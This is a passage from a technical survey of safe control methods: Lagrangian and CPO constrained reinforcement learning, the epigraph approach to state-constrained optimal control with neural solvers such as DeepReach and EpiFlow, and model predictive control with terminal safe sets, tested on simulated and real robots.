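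The example also shows why violations occur during training. The multiplier rises only after the learner has measured an excess, and the policy may meanwhile become better at collecting reward in unsafe ways. With Achiam and colleagues' four-legged robot, for example, the Lagrangian method roughly met the constraint until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run and its safety cost rose sharply. A starting multiplier of 1,000 prevented violations in simpler tasks but substantially reduced the return. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports that most of the algorithms it tested struggled to find a consistently safe policy because of oscillations near the constraint boundary.

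Delay and overshoot are familiar problems in control engineering, so some researchers use control methods to set the multiplier. One variant adds terms for the current excess and its rate of change, as in a PID controller. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which estimates disturbances and compensates for them. On the simulated driving task CarButton, the constraint violation rate during training was 89.8% with the classical update, 85.1% with PID and 50.2% with ADRC. On CarCircle, the rates were 46.7%, 52.8% and 21.4%. Better tuning of the multiplier helps, but even the best of these methods spent much of its training over the limit.

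### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization, or CPO, to stay close to the budget throughout training. CPO computes a new multiplier at every update instead of waiting for an old one to catch up. It first runs the current policy and estimates how a small change Δ in the policy's parameters would affect the return and the safety cost. With g and b as the gradients of these two quantities, it then solves

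maximise g·Δ subject to J_C − d + b·Δ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ.

The first constraint keeps the predicted safety cost within the budget. The second limits how much the policy may change in one update (the *trust region*), because the predictions are reliable only for small changes. The matrix H describes how sensitive the policy's action probabilities are to its parameters. CPO then shortens the step if necessary, until estimates from the recorded runs satisfy both constraints. If no change within the trust region can bring the cost back under budget, CPO takes a *recovery step*, which reduces the cost without regard to the reward.

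Violations still occur because the gradients come from a limited number of runs and the predictions are approximate. For an exact version of the update that starts from a policy within the budget, Achiam and colleagues prove that the next policy's cost is at most

d + √(2δ)·γε/(1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest average change in long-run cost, in any state, from letting the new policy choose one action before returning to the old one. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the possible excess is 140. If a step costs at most 1, the discounted total can't exceed 100 anyway, so the bound guarantees nothing in this case. Wachi and colleagues list no theoretical safety guarantee for CPO, either during training or after it. According to their survey, the methods with guarantees during training typically constrain every step instead of a cumulative total.

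In practice, CPO's constraint violations were smaller than its bound allowed. It brought the safety cost almost exactly to the limit in the simpler tasks of the 2017 paper, and it enforced the constraints more consistently than a Lagrangian method with the same trust region.

The recovery step becomes a problem when the budget is zero. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, give the example of a place where one action is rewarding and safe and another is dangerous. An untrained policy sometimes takes the dangerous action there. A recovery step lowers the cost partly by making visits to the place less likely, and later updates never make them more likely again, so the policy misses reward it could have earned safely. SB-TRPO instead requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest possible cost reduction, 75% in the main experiments, which leaves room to improve the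 reward.

Lagrangian methods have a different problem with a zero budget. The multiplier can rise but never fall, because the average cost is never below zero. If early accidents push the multiplier too high, the policy stays overcautious.

### Recent comparisons

The field has produced many alternatives. *CSPO* (2026) compares its own method with eleven others from five families, including Lagrangian, penalty-based and CPO-like methods. Wagner and colleagues set the cost limit to zero and trained eleven methods, including their own, for 20 million steps on tasks from Safety Gymnasium. They measured the share of episodes without any violation and the average return, with the return of every violating episode set to zero. The table gives this return first and the violation-free share second, for three of their seven tasks:

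| Method | Point Goal | Car Circle | Hopper Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1.3; 47% | 7.5; 86% | 510; 58% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.09; 79% | 11; 81% | 72; 60% |
| CPO | −1.3; 86% | 0.96; 99% | 880; 100% |
| SB-TRPO | 1.6; 68% | 7.5; 99% | 860; 100% |

PPO and TRPO are standard learning algorithms that limit the size of each policy update. On Point Goal, where a robot must reach a goal without touching hazards, CPO was the safest of the four methods but had a negative return. SB-TRPO had a positive return and was safer than PPO-Lagrangian, but almost a third of its episodes still contained a violation. Setting the budget to zero did not eliminate violations on the harder tasks. Wagner and colleagues attribute part of the remaining violations to rare cost signals and noisy gradients, and recommend adding safeguards at deployment. Raising the existing methods' limit to 15 made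 them less safe on the easier tasks without earning much more reward.

More recent results with standard methods are similar. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), fully trained PPO-Lagrangian policies on a driving task had a violation rate of 20.8% and a catastrophe rate of 13.2%. With added signals from a model that interprets images and text, the rates were 19.8% and 12.7%, which the paper does not count as a detectable improvement.

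### When to use a budget and when to forbid

Budgets make sense for harms that people can tolerate in small amounts. Schmid and colleagues give the example of an office that reaches 26 °C instead of 23 °C in summer, which is unpleasant but reversible. Wagner and colleagues mention wear on machinery and the use of limited resources. Banning such harms entirely may leave the controller unable to do anything useful. Gu, Yang and colleagues warn in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a cost limit of zero can lead to poor reward.

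The argument for a hard constraint is strongest when a single failure is a catastrophe. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues object that a budget on expected cost permits rare catastrophes as long as the average stays low. A budget of 0.005 crashes per run allows 5,000 crashes in a million runs. The average can also hide where the risk falls. If one start in 200 is especially difficult, a policy that always crashes from there and never crashes elsewhere still meets the budget. A hard constraint excludes such a policy, and it need not make learning worse, since Oh, Nguyen and colleagues prove that a learner can still find the best safe policy while using a suitable safety filter.

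A hard constraint is useful only if some policy can satisfy it. In the simulations by Schmid and colleagues, random disturbances follow a normal distribution, which has no upper limit. From any position, there is some chance that the next disturbance will push the robot into an obstacle, so the maximal safe set is empty. A chance constraint still works because it limits risk to a level that some policy can achieve.

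The alternative, a robust safe set, guarantees safety only while disturbances stay within an assumed limit. If the disturbance is normally distributed and the limit is five standard deviations, about one draw in 1.7 million exceeds it. A controller that makes ten decisions per second would encounter such a disturbance about every two days.

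## Finding the best safe policy with a value function

Many policies may satisfy a hard constraint, and some cost far more than others. A cart that never moves is safe, and so is one that brakes at the last possible moment. Optimal control can search for the cheapest safe policy directly by putting the cost and the constraint into one problem:

J*(x, t) = min over controls of [ ∫ₜᵀ ℓ(x(s), u(s)) ds + φ(x(T)) ]

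subject to ẋ = F(x, u) and h(x(s)) ≥ 0 for every s from t to T.

Here ℓ is the cost per second, φ is a final cost and T is the end of the task. Control theorists call this the *state-constrained optimal control problem*. Its value J*(x, t) is the lowest cost of finishing the task from x without entering the failure set. If no safe plan exists, J* is infinite by convention.

### Why ordinary dynamic programming struggles

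Without the constraint on h, the reasoning behind the linear quadratic regulator carries over to continuous time and gives

∂J*/∂t + min over u of [ℓ(x, u) + ∇J* · F(x, u)] = 0.

This equation relies on the slopes of J*, but the constraint can make J* jump. Suppose the cart should park at the wall, and the cost grows by 1 per second for each metre of gap. From 1 m away at 2 m/s, only full braking is safe. The gap after t seconds is then (1 − t)² metres, and the total cost is one third. From 0.99 m at the same speed, the cart can't stop in time, so the cost is infinite. J* can also jump between two finite values, for example at the last point where a boat carried by a current can still take the short way round a rock.

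Soner (1986), in *Optimal control with state space constraint I*, showed in what sense J* still solves the equation, and proved that J* is continuous under an extra assumption about the dynamics. This assumption usually requires that, at every boundary point of the constraint set, some permitted control moves the state strictly inward. According to *An algorithmic guide for finite-dimensional optimal control problems* (2022), a plan that slightly violates the constraint then always has a safe plan at a distance proportional to the violation. Neighbouring states therefore have similar costs.

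The cart fails this test for the same reason its constraint set fails Nagumo's condition. So does any position limit on a vehicle controlled through its acceleration. Shrinking the constraint set to the maximal safe set does not help, because even full braking only keeps the cart on the edge of that set.

Without such an assumption, the equation can have several solutions. Bokanowski, Forcadel and Zidani (2011), in *Deterministic state-constrained optimal control problems without controllability assumptions*, worked out what must be added to the equation to single out J*. Two of them then found a way to avoid the difficulty.

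### Adding a cost allowance

In *A general Hamilton-Jacobi framework for nonlinear state-constrained control problems*, Altarovici, Bokanowski and Zidani (2013) fix a cost limit z and ask whether some safe plan from state x costs no more than z. The pairs (x, z) for which such a plan exists lie on or above the graph of J*. This region is called the *epigraph* of J*, which gives the method its name.

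An auxiliary function answers the question:

A(x, t, z) = min over controls of max{ cost − z, −(lowest margin) }.

The first term is positive if a plan exceeds its allowance, and the second if it enters the failure set. Their maximum is at most zero only for a plan that does neither, so

J*(x, t) = the smallest z for which A(x, t, z) ≤ 0.

Suppose that only three plans are available. The last three columns give the larger of the two terms for three different allowances:

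| Plan | Cost | Lowest margin | z = 5 | z = 6 | z = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| Smallest value (A) | | | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |

An allowance of 5 fails because plan 1 is unsafe and the other two plans have costs above 5. An allowance of 6 succeeds with plan 2, and every smaller allowance fails, so the best safe cost is 6. The controller also needs the right z to choose a plan. With z = 5, the unsafe plan 1 has the smallest value. With z = 12, plan 3 has the smallest value, and it keeps the widest margin but has a cost of 9.

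The calculation uses no penalty for violations. If the designer instead added a penalty of λ per unit of violation, plan 1 would be optimal for every λ below 4. As with the safety value function, doubling h changes the value of A but not its sign, so the best safe cost stays at 6. Altarovici and colleagues prove this for any two suitable functions that describe the same constraint set.

The proof that the method finds J* has two directions. If a safe plan costs at most z, both terms are at most zero for that plan, so A ≤ 0. Conversely, if A ≤ 0 and some plan attains the minimum, that plan is safe and costs at most z.

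The second half can fail if no plan attains the minimum. In a counterexample from the same paper, a point moves right at speed 1 and must also move either up or down at speed 1, inside a corridor that narrows to zero width halfway along. As the zigzags get finer, they come ever closer to the straight line through the gap, so A approaches zero for a large enough allowance. But no zigzag fits through the gap, so J* is infinite. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the system can follow any blend of two available motions, with the corresponding blend of their costs.

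### An equation without jumps

For any fixed control, a small change in the starting state changes the cost and the lowest margin only slightly. Taking maxima and minima preserves this, so A is continuous even where J* jumps. For the cart at 2 m/s with a large allowance, reducing the gap from 1 m to 0.99 m raises A from 0 to 0.01, while J* goes from one third to infinity.

To compute A by dynamic programming, one treats the unspent allowance as an extra state variable that falls by ℓ at every step. (The previous section did the same with an unspent safety budget.) In discrete time,

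A_k(x, z) = max{ −h(x), min over u of A_{k+1}(f(x, u), z − ℓ(x, u)) },

and at the last step A_N(x, z) = max{ℓ_N(x) − z, −h(x)}. Apart from the allowance and the reversed signs, this is the equation for the safety value function. The continuous-time version is again a Hamilton–Jacobi equation:

min{ −∂A/∂t − min over u of [∇ₓA · F(x, u) − ℓ(x, u) ∂A/∂z], A + h(x) } = 0,

with A(x, T, z) = max{φ(x) − z, −h(x)}. Altarovici and colleagues prove that A is its only continuous solution in the viscosity sense, with no inward-pointing condition. They extend the method to endless tasks and to games against an opponent.

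The original problem enforces the constraint only until time T, so a plan could end with the cart half a metre from the wall and still moving at 2 m/s. A condition on the final state can rule this out, and it adds one term to the maximum.

Altarovici and colleagues tested the method on a boat that has to reach an island in a canal using as little fuel as possible while avoiding two obstacles. The boat's top speed is 1, but the current reaches 2 in mid-channel, so from some positions no control can keep the boat from hitting an obstacle. They solved the equation on a 70 × 70 × 70 grid over the boat's two coordinates and the allowance.

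The extra variable z takes up one grid dimension, so a grid that could handle six dimensions has room for only five state variables. Altarovici and colleagues argue that only the surface where A = 0 matters, and that a solver which tracks this surface locally needs little more work than one without z. This saves one dimension, but the work still grows exponentially with the number of the others.

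### Training a network to satisfy the equation

A neural network can replace the grid. It takes a state and a time and returns an estimate of the value function. Software can differentiate the network exactly, so it can calculate at any point the *residual*, which measures how far the estimate is from satisfying the Hamilton–Jacobi equation. Training reduces the residual at randomly chosen points and needs no solved examples. *DeepReach* (2020), by Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin, applied this approach to the safety value function.

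Because the loss contains the network's derivatives, the choice of activation function matters more than usual. *Enhancing the Performance of DeepReach on High-Dimensional Systems through Optimizing Activation Functions* (Wang and Wu, 2023) compares activation functions on a three-dimensional system and a nine-dimensional collision problem with several vehicles.

Wang and colleagues also fit the network to approximate solutions at selected points, which stabilises training. They obtain these solutions by optimising individual trajectories, minimising a sum of e^(−αh) over each trajectory, with a large constant α, instead of maximising the lowest margin. With α = 10, a moment with a margin of 0.2 adds 0.135 to the sum and one with a margin of 1 adds 0.00005, so the moments with the lowest margins dominate. In their experiments, this gave more accurate values than maximising the lowest margin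 with a gradient-free method.

These networks represent safety alone. Tayal, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *A Physics-Informed Machine Learning Framework for Safe and Optimal Control*, train a network to represent A, and so include the cost. ("Physics-informed" means that the training loss contains a known equation.) Their method assumes that the dynamics are known and works as follows:

1. Draw random states, times and allowances, beginning with the final time T, where A is known.
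2. Train the network on two losses, the residual of the equation and the error at time T, while gradually extending the range of times back to the start.
3. In use, find the smallest acceptable z for the current state by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.
4. Apply the control that makes A fall fastest, or rise most slowly, at that z.

The network has three hidden layers of 256 units. For the largest task, with 20 state variables, it has about 138,000 parameters. A grid over the state and the allowance with only ten points per axis would need 10²¹ values.

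### Results when the dynamics are known

Tayal, Singh and colleagues tried the method on three simulated tasks. The first is a version of the boat problem with two round boulders and a penalty for distance from the goal. The second has eight state variables and involves a vehicle following a moving target among five obstacles. In the third, five agents must reach their goals without colliding.

They compared it with three kinds of controller. MPPI (model predictive path integral control) simulates thousands of random control sequences at every step and favours the cheap ones, with a penalty for violations. The second kind passes MPPI's output through a safety filter based on a control barrier function. C-SAC is a reinforcement learning method that also treats safety as a soft constraint. The table gives the share of runs without a violation, followed by the increase in mean cost relative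 to the epigraph method:

| Method | Boat | Following a target | Five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epigraph network | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MPPI | 89%; +33% | 72%; +18% | 90%; +148% |
| MPPI with safety filter | 100%; +51% | 100%; +42% | 100%; +192% |
| C-SAC | 76%; +7.5% | 66%; +101% | collisions; +164% |

The filtered controllers were equally safe but had much higher costs. The filter corrects one action at a time for a controller that did not plan around the obstacles, whereas the epigraph method accounts for the whole route. Costs were averaged only over safe runs. If the baselines crashed mostly from difficult starting points, excluding those runs would have lowered their average costs, which were still higher than the epigraph method's.

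Some details make the comparison less decisive. The reward listed for C-SAC has a fixed penalty of 100 for a violation, and MPPI's penalty weight is 100 in every task, so other settings might have balanced safety and performance better. The 20-dimensional task is also easier than its size suggests. Ten of the variables are goal positions that never change, and the agents control their velocities directly, so they need no room to brake.

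The boat task is small enough to solve on a grid, so the network can be checked against that solution. The grid solution took about 390 minutes to compute, and the network took 122 minutes to train. The network's mean squared error was 0.36 for costs between 0 and 14.76, or a typical error of 0.6, about 4% of the range.

### Learning from recorded data

In *offline* reinforcement learning, the learner has only a fixed record of states, actions and outcomes, with no model and no chance to experiment. Tayal, Tayal and Prakash (2026), in *EpiFlow*, bring the epigraph method to this setting. In the sign convention used here, their recursion is

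A(x, z) = max{ −h(x), γ · min over u of A(x′, z′) }, with z′ = (z − ℓ(x))/γ,

where x′ is the next state. The allowance is divided by γ at each step because later costs count for less.

The task has no final time, so nothing in the recursion forces A to depend on z. A function that ignores z and describes safety alone satisfies it exactly. Networks trained on the recursion did drift toward that solution, and then gave almost the same answer for every allowance. EpiFlow therefore trains two more networks, one for the lowest cost when safety is ignored and one for safety when cost is ignored, and penalises A whenever it falls below

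max{ lowest cost without the constraint − z, −(best achievable margin) }.

In the example with three plans, this bound is max{4 − z, −1}. At z = 5 the bound is −1, while the true value of A is 0.5, because the bound combines the low cost of plan 1 with the wide margin of plan 3. The bound keeps the network sensitive to z, but it can't replace the recursion.

The minimum over u causes another problem, since a network may assign an excellent value to an action that isn't in the recorded data. EpiFlow uses only recorded actions and fits A with an error that gives nine times as much weight to outcomes better than the current estimate as to worse ones. With equal weights, 88.9% of boat runs were safe, compared with 100% under the nine-to-one weighting. A generative model then learns to imitate the recorded actions, and the final policy searches for actions that have a good value of A and stay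 close to the recorded ones.

The main tests cover nine tasks, with 500 starting states and five training runs each. The table shows scaled return (higher is better), followed by scaled violation count (0.1 is about one violation per episode). BEAR-Lag uses a Lagrange multiplier, while FISOR and V-OCBF prioritize safety. HalfCheetah and Hopper are simulated running robots with a speed limit, and CarButton1 is a navigation task with obstacles.

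| Method | Boat | HalfCheetah | Hopper | CarButton1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAR-Lag | 0.78; 1.66 | 0.97; 15.60 | 0.36; 17.30 | 0.21; 8.68 |
| FISOR | 0.73; 0.86 | 0.77; 0 | 0.02; 0.16 | −0.27; 0.44 |
| V-OCBF | 0.59; 0 | 0.43; 0 | −0.04; 0.05 | −0.45; 0.05 |
| EpiFlow | 0.82; 0 | 0.93; 0 | 0.15; 0.05 | −0.14; 0.07 |

EpiFlow had no recorded violations on four of the nine tasks. On the others it averaged between 0.1 and 1 violation per episode, which is safe by the benchmark's standard but breaks a hard constraint. Its return on CarButton1 was below the lowest return used for the scale, so the policy there keeps violations low largely by making little progress on the task.

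Part of the improvement might have come from the generative model, so Tayal, Tayal and Prakash combined the same kind of model with FISOR's value function, which represents safety alone. This combination had a lower return than EpiFlow on seven of the nine tasks and more violations on seven, so the allowance contributes to the improvement.

### What an approximate solution loses

The epigraph theorem applies to the exact function A. If a network's estimate of A is slightly too low, an unsafe state or an allowance too small to meet can appear acceptable. Errors in the slope of A also matter. The cart brakes fully or not at all depending only on whether A rises or falls with speed, so an estimated slope with the wrong sign can release the brakes when the cart should be braking fully.

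A small residual does not guarantee a small error. For example, the equation |f′| = 1, with f = 0 at both ends of an interval, has many zigzag solutions with slopes of 1 and −1 that satisfy it everywhere except at their corners. Random training points almost never land on a corner, so the residual is almost always zero at every training point for any of these zigzags, but only one of them is the viscosity solution. Starting from the known values at T makes this kind of mistake less likely but does not rule it out.

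Tayal, Singh and colleagues compensate by requiring A ≤ δ, with δ set to 0 for the boat, −0.04 for the vehicle following a target and −0.09 for the five agents. In the three-plan example, δ = −0.1 raises the allowance to 6.1, and the controller still chooses plan 2. With δ = −0.3, plan 2 no longer qualifies because its margin is only 0.2, so the controller switches to plan 3 and the cost rises from 6 to 9. A less accurate network can therefore make the controller considerably more cautious.

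A statistical test on 300,000 sampled states is used to choose δ. The result holds for at least 99.9% of the accepted states for the boat and the five agents, and at least 99% for the vehicle following a target, whereas the original problem allowed no exceptions. A similar test bounds the error in the predicted cost. In the boat task, this error is below 13.6% of the highest possible cost for 99% of states, so the policy's actual cost may be noticeably higher than the network predicts.

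EpiFlow has no such test and describes its guarantees as empirical. It also discounts distant violations as well as distant costs, so a small network error can hide a distant violation. With γ = 0.99, a violation of size 1 that is 500 steps away raises A to only 0.0066. The exact value for a state that can stay safe forever, with enough allowance, is 0. A network error of 0.01 is enough to confuse the two.

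Tayal, Tayal and Prakash attribute most of the remaining violations to sparse data near the edge of the constraint set, where the network's allowance can be too optimistic. The method also assumes that an action always has the same result. A robust policy would have to prepare for the worst possible result, but the recorded data contain only the result that occurred.

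## Predictive control with a safe set at the end of the plan

The methods in the previous section compute a value for every state before the system starts. *Model predictive control* (MPC) does most of its computation while the system is running. The controller plans only from the current state, carries out the start of the plan, then plans again. This makes MPC practical for systems with many state variables, but a short plan can end just before an accident that it has made unavoidable. In theory, requiring every plan to end in a safe set prevents this.

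### Plan, act, plan again

An MPC controller repeats the same loop at every time step:

1. Measure the current state and call it x₀.
2. Find the inputs u₀, …, u_{N−1} that minimise the sum of the charges per step, ℓ, and the final charge, ℓ_N, subject to the dynamics, the input limits and h(x) ≥ 0 at every planned state.
3. Apply u₀ only.
4. Return to step 1.

The number of planned steps, N, is the *horizon*. Each plan is open-loop, but the controller measures the state before making the next one, so it is a feedback policy overall. Limits that the linear quadratic regulator (LQR) cannot include, such as the 15° limit on the Cessna's elevator, become constraints in step 2.

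Grüne (2013), in *Nominal Model Predictive Control*, traces predictive control to a 1963 paper by Propoi. Computers were too slow for it until the 1970s, when chemical plants adopted it for processes slow enough to leave time for the calculation.

Suppose the cart should get to the wall as soon as possible, so its cost is the sum of the planned gaps. A step lasts 0.1 s and the horizon is three steps. The cart starts 1.2 m from the wall at its top speed of 2 m/s:

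| Gap now | Planned gaps | Can the cart still stop? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m | 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 m | Yes |
| 1.0 m | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 m | Only by braking fully now |
| 0.8 m | 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 m | No |
| 0.6 m | 0.4, 0.2, 0 m | No |
| 0.4 m | No valid plan | No |

The mistake is the plan made 1 m from the wall. It keeps the cart off the wall at all three steps, but its first step takes the cart to 0.8 m, where it still needs 1 m to stop. The solver finds valid plans for two more steps. At 0.4 m, even full braking would cover 0.51 m within the horizon, so no valid plan is left, and the cart hits the wall at about 1.55 m/s.

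A longer horizon would help. With 11 steps, one second of the plan remains after the first step, which is enough time to stop from any speed the cart can reach. So if the whole plan avoids the wall, its first step can't make a crash unavoidable. For most systems, though, the necessary horizon is unknown, and *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) adds that even when it is known, computing a plan that long may take too much time.

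### Why a safe ending is enough

The alternative is a *terminal constraint*, which requires the last planned state x_N to be in a safe set S (the *terminal set*). For the cart, S can be the maximal safe set, d ≥ v²/4. From 1.2 m, the optimal three-step plan is now to roll for one step and brake fully for two. This plan ends at 0.64 m and 1.6 m/s, on the edge of S. From 1 m, every valid plan starts with full braking, and the cart comes to rest at the wall. Three steps are enough because the cart can still stop in time from any state in S.

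The terminal constraint gives the controller *recursive feasibility*, meaning that if it has a valid plan now, it will have one at every later step. The proof reuses the old plan. Suppose the inputs u₀, …, u_{N−1} lead from x₀ through allowed states to x_N in S.

1. The controller applies u₀. If the model is exact, the system is now in x₁.
2. The remaining inputs u₁, …, u_{N−1} still lead from there to x_N.
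3. Because S is control invariant, some permitted input ū takes the system from x_N to another state in S.
4. The inputs u₁, …, u_{N−1}, ū are therefore a valid N-step plan from x₁.

The same argument applies at every step, so the system never enters the failure set. In the cart's plan above, removing the rolling step leaves two braking steps, and the added input is a third braking step.

The proof requires a valid plan at the start, but the plan doesn't have to be optimal. If the solver later runs out of time, the controller can follow the shifted plan. Wang and colleagues point out that if S is the maximal safe set, a valid plan exists from every state in S for any horizon N, because the controller can follow the safest policy for N steps and still be in S.

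The same shift can also show that the system reaches its target. Grüne's condition is that every state x in S has a permitted input u that keeps the next state in S and satisfies

ℓ_N(f(x, u)) ≤ ℓ_N(x) − ℓ(x, u).

The terminal cost must fall by at least the cost of the extra step. The shifted plan's total cost is then at least ℓ(x₀, u₀) lower than the old plan's, because the shifted plan drops the first step and the fall in terminal cost offsets the cost of the new last step. The best plan costs no more than the shifted one, so the planned cost keeps falling until the system reaches the target. In computer science terms, the terminal set provides safety and the terminal cost provides liveness.

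If the terminal set changes during operation, for example because a robot discovers new obstacles, successive terminal sets must also be compatible with each other, even if each is invariant by itself (*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, 2026). Suppose the cart's plan ends 0.64 m from the wall at 1.6 m/s, and a new camera image shows that the wall is 10 cm closer than expected. The plan now ends 0.54 m from the wall, too close for that speed, so the shifted plan is no longer valid.

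### Terminal sets from equilibria and linear design

The simplest terminal set consists of states in which the system can stand still. This is safe, but it can make the system move very slowly. With a three-step horizon, only 0.2 s of the plan remains after the first step, so a cart that starts from rest and must always plan to stop by the end can never go faster than 0.4 m/s.

Local linear design gives a larger set around the target. In the opening example, with x⁺ = x + u, a penalty of x² + u² at each step, and moves limited to 2, the LQR rule u = −0.618x respects the limit within 3.24 of the target. It also shrinks the error at each step, so those states form an invariant set. A designer can use this set as S and the LQR rule's total future penalty, 1.618x², as the final penalty.

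Planning lets the controller start farther from the target, because N steps can bring the state up to 2N closer. With a horizon of four steps, the controller has a valid plan from anywhere within 11.24 of the target. From x = 10, it plans the states 8, 6, 4 and 2, with a cost of 232 for the four steps and a terminal cost of 6.5. The total of 238.5 is the lowest possible cost over an infinite horizon, because the terminal cost at x = 2 equals the lowest possible cost of continuing from there.

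For a nonlinear system, the designer first approximates the dynamics near the target with a linear model and solves the LQR problem for it. The terminal set is an ellipse around the target, small enough that the LQR rule respects all the limits inside it and the approximation error doesn't cancel the fall in cost. This works only if there is room around the target. A cart that should park exactly at the wall has no such ellipse, because any ellipse around its target includes positions beyond the wall.

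### Terminal sets from earlier runs

When a system repeats the same task, *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks* (Rosolia and Borrelli, 2016) uses every state visited in previous successful runs as the terminal set. From each of these states, a recorded sequence of inputs led safely to the target, so the next recorded input can serve as ū in the proof. The terminal cost of a state is the lowest cost of reaching the target from it in any recorded run.

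With this terminal cost and an exact model, no run can cost more than the one before. At the start of a new run, the controller could repeat the first N steps of the last run and finish as that run did, so its best plan costs no more than the last run. After each step, the cost of the best plan falls by at least the cost of that step. The new run therefore costs no more than its first plan.

Rosolia and Borrelli tried the method on a two-variable linear system with limits on its state and inputs, using a horizon of four steps. The objective to be minimized was 57.20 in the first run, which used a simple controller. It fell to 49.93 in the next run and then settled at 49.92, which matches the exact optimum. In a second example, a simulated car had to go around an obstacle and stop at a point 54 units away. It took 39 steps in the first run, then 21, 18, 17 and finally 16.

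The method needs a successful run to start from. For a race car, Rosolia and Borrelli suggest a very slow lap, and *SIT-LMPC* (2026), a later variant, also allows safe human demonstrations. Using a set of separate recorded points also makes the optimization harder to solve, because the plan must end exactly on one of them.

For linear systems with convex constraints, states between the recorded ones are also safe. *Sample-Based Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems* (2019) proves that the convex hull of its safe sets, which includes all weighted averages of their states, is control invariant. From the midpoint of two safe states, applying the average of their next inputs leads to the average of their next states. This can fail when the constraints are not convex. If one run passed an obstacle on the left and another on the right, the average of their paths may go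 through it.

*Learning How to Autonomously Race a Car* (Rosolia and Borrelli, 2019) applied the idea to a small real race car. Its terminal set is the convex hull of nearby states from earlier laps. Because the car's dynamics are nonlinear, the argument that a safe continuation exists holds only where a linear model describes them well across the hull. Lap times fell until the car's behaviour settled, and its lateral acceleration showed that it was driving at the limit of its handling. *Vehicle Drift Emergence* (2026) builds a similar set from 16 neighbouring states in each of the last two accepted laps.

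Recorded runs are less informative when disturbances differ from one run to the next. A cart that stopped within a metre on a dry floor may need more room on a wet one. *Robust Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems Performing Iterative Tasks* (2019) states that the usual shifting argument no longer proves safety in this case, so its controller needs a set that is invariant under every disturbance the controller allows for.

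### A learned terminal set on a robot arm

A learned safety value function can provide a terminal set without requiring recorded runs or a target in open space. Wang and colleagues require the last planned state to satisfy V(x_N) ≥ 0.05, where V is a neural network's estimate of the safety value function and 0.05 is a buffer against errors in that estimate. If V were exact, the resulting terminal set would be nearly the largest possible.

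The controller was tested on a simulated Flexiv Rizon 10s, a robot arm with seven joints. The state consists of each joint's angle and speed, and the inputs are the joint torques. The arm had to carry a heavy load around a cylindrical obstacle to a target position, with less torque than usual. Under these conditions, a moving arm can be unable to stop in time. The cost function was the distance to the target.

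Wang and colleagues compared three controllers from 100 random starting states each, with 15 seconds per trial. One was their own, and another was MPC without the terminal constraint. The third passed the commands from that plain MPC through a safety filter, which used the same learned value function to correct them. A planning step lasted 0.04 s, so horizons of 6 to 15 steps covered between 0.24 and 0.6 s. The table gives the share of trials without a collision, followed by the average distance to the target:

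| Horizon | With terminal constraint | Plain MPC | Plain MPC with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 steps | 80%; 35 cm | 53%; 35 cm | 80%; 38 cm |
| 8 steps | 81%; 40 cm | 70%; 35 cm | 83%; 41 cm |
| 10 steps | 84%; 43 cm | 81%; 38 cm | 88%; 44 cm |
| 12 steps | 84%; 44 cm | 83%; 41 cm | 90%; 45 cm |
| 15 steps | 88%; 47 cm | 84%; 44 cm | 82%; 45 cm |

At the shortest horizon, the terminal constraint raised the safety rate by 27 percentage points. At 15 steps the gain was 4 points, which could easily be chance with 100 trials per controller. The filter had the highest safety rate at 8, 10 and 12 steps, but again by small margins.

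The distances cover the whole movement, including the approach, so they do not measure how accurately the arm finished. Each controller's average also includes only its own collision-free trials. At six steps, plain MPC's average covers only 53 trials, which were probably easier than the 80 that the other controllers completed. The distances increase with the horizon, possibly because more of the difficult trials succeed. With those reservations, the terminal constraint increased the average distance by up to 5 cm compared with plain MPC. It also kept the arm slightly further from the obstacle at every horizon except six steps.

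The terminal constraint also made planning slower, because the solver has to evaluate the network repeatedly. A six-step plan took 34 ms on average with the constraint and 10 ms without it. Plain MPC could plan 15 steps ahead in 23 ms, with a safety rate of 84%. In this simulation, a longer horizon therefore achieved a similar safety rate with less planning time. Wang and colleagues expect that optimising the network code would make planning faster.

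The difference was larger on the real arm. In 10 trials with a horizon of 12 steps, the safety rate was 80% with the terminal constraint, 30% for plain MPC and 40% with the filter. The obstacle existed only in software, and the arm moved more slowly than in the simulation to protect people and equipment. The average distances were similar for all three controllers. The result is encouraging, but ten trials are too few to estimate the size of the difference.

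### Why the proof did not carry over

The proof guarantees that the arm will never collide if the controller's first plan is valid. In the simulations, however, 83 of the 500 trials with the terminal constraint ended in a collision. In 72 of those, the solver failed to satisfy the terminal constraint before the collision, even though the arm was still inside the safe set according to the learned value function.

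If the set were invariant and the model exact, a valid plan would have existed in all 72 cases. Wang and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the difficulty of finding one. The planning problem is not convex, so their solver replaces it with a series of simpler approximations and stops after at most 15 rounds. It may therefore miss a valid plan even if one exists. The exact value function has creases, and its smooth neural approximation can change sharply within a small region, which makes it hard for the solver to compute how to adjust the plan.

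The learned set may also be wrong, because a network's estimate of V is not guaranteed to define an invariant set. In some of the 72 cases, there may therefore have been no valid plan to find. A larger buffer would exclude more of the wrongly included states but would also make the constraint harder to satisfy, which in Wang and colleagues' experience can make the solver unstable.

The model was also inexact on the real arm, where the load weighed 7.5 kg but the value function had been trained for 6.8 kg. Wang and colleagues report that the mismatch did not affect performance, but the proof assumes that the arm arrives exactly where the model predicts.

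### When the solver finds no plan

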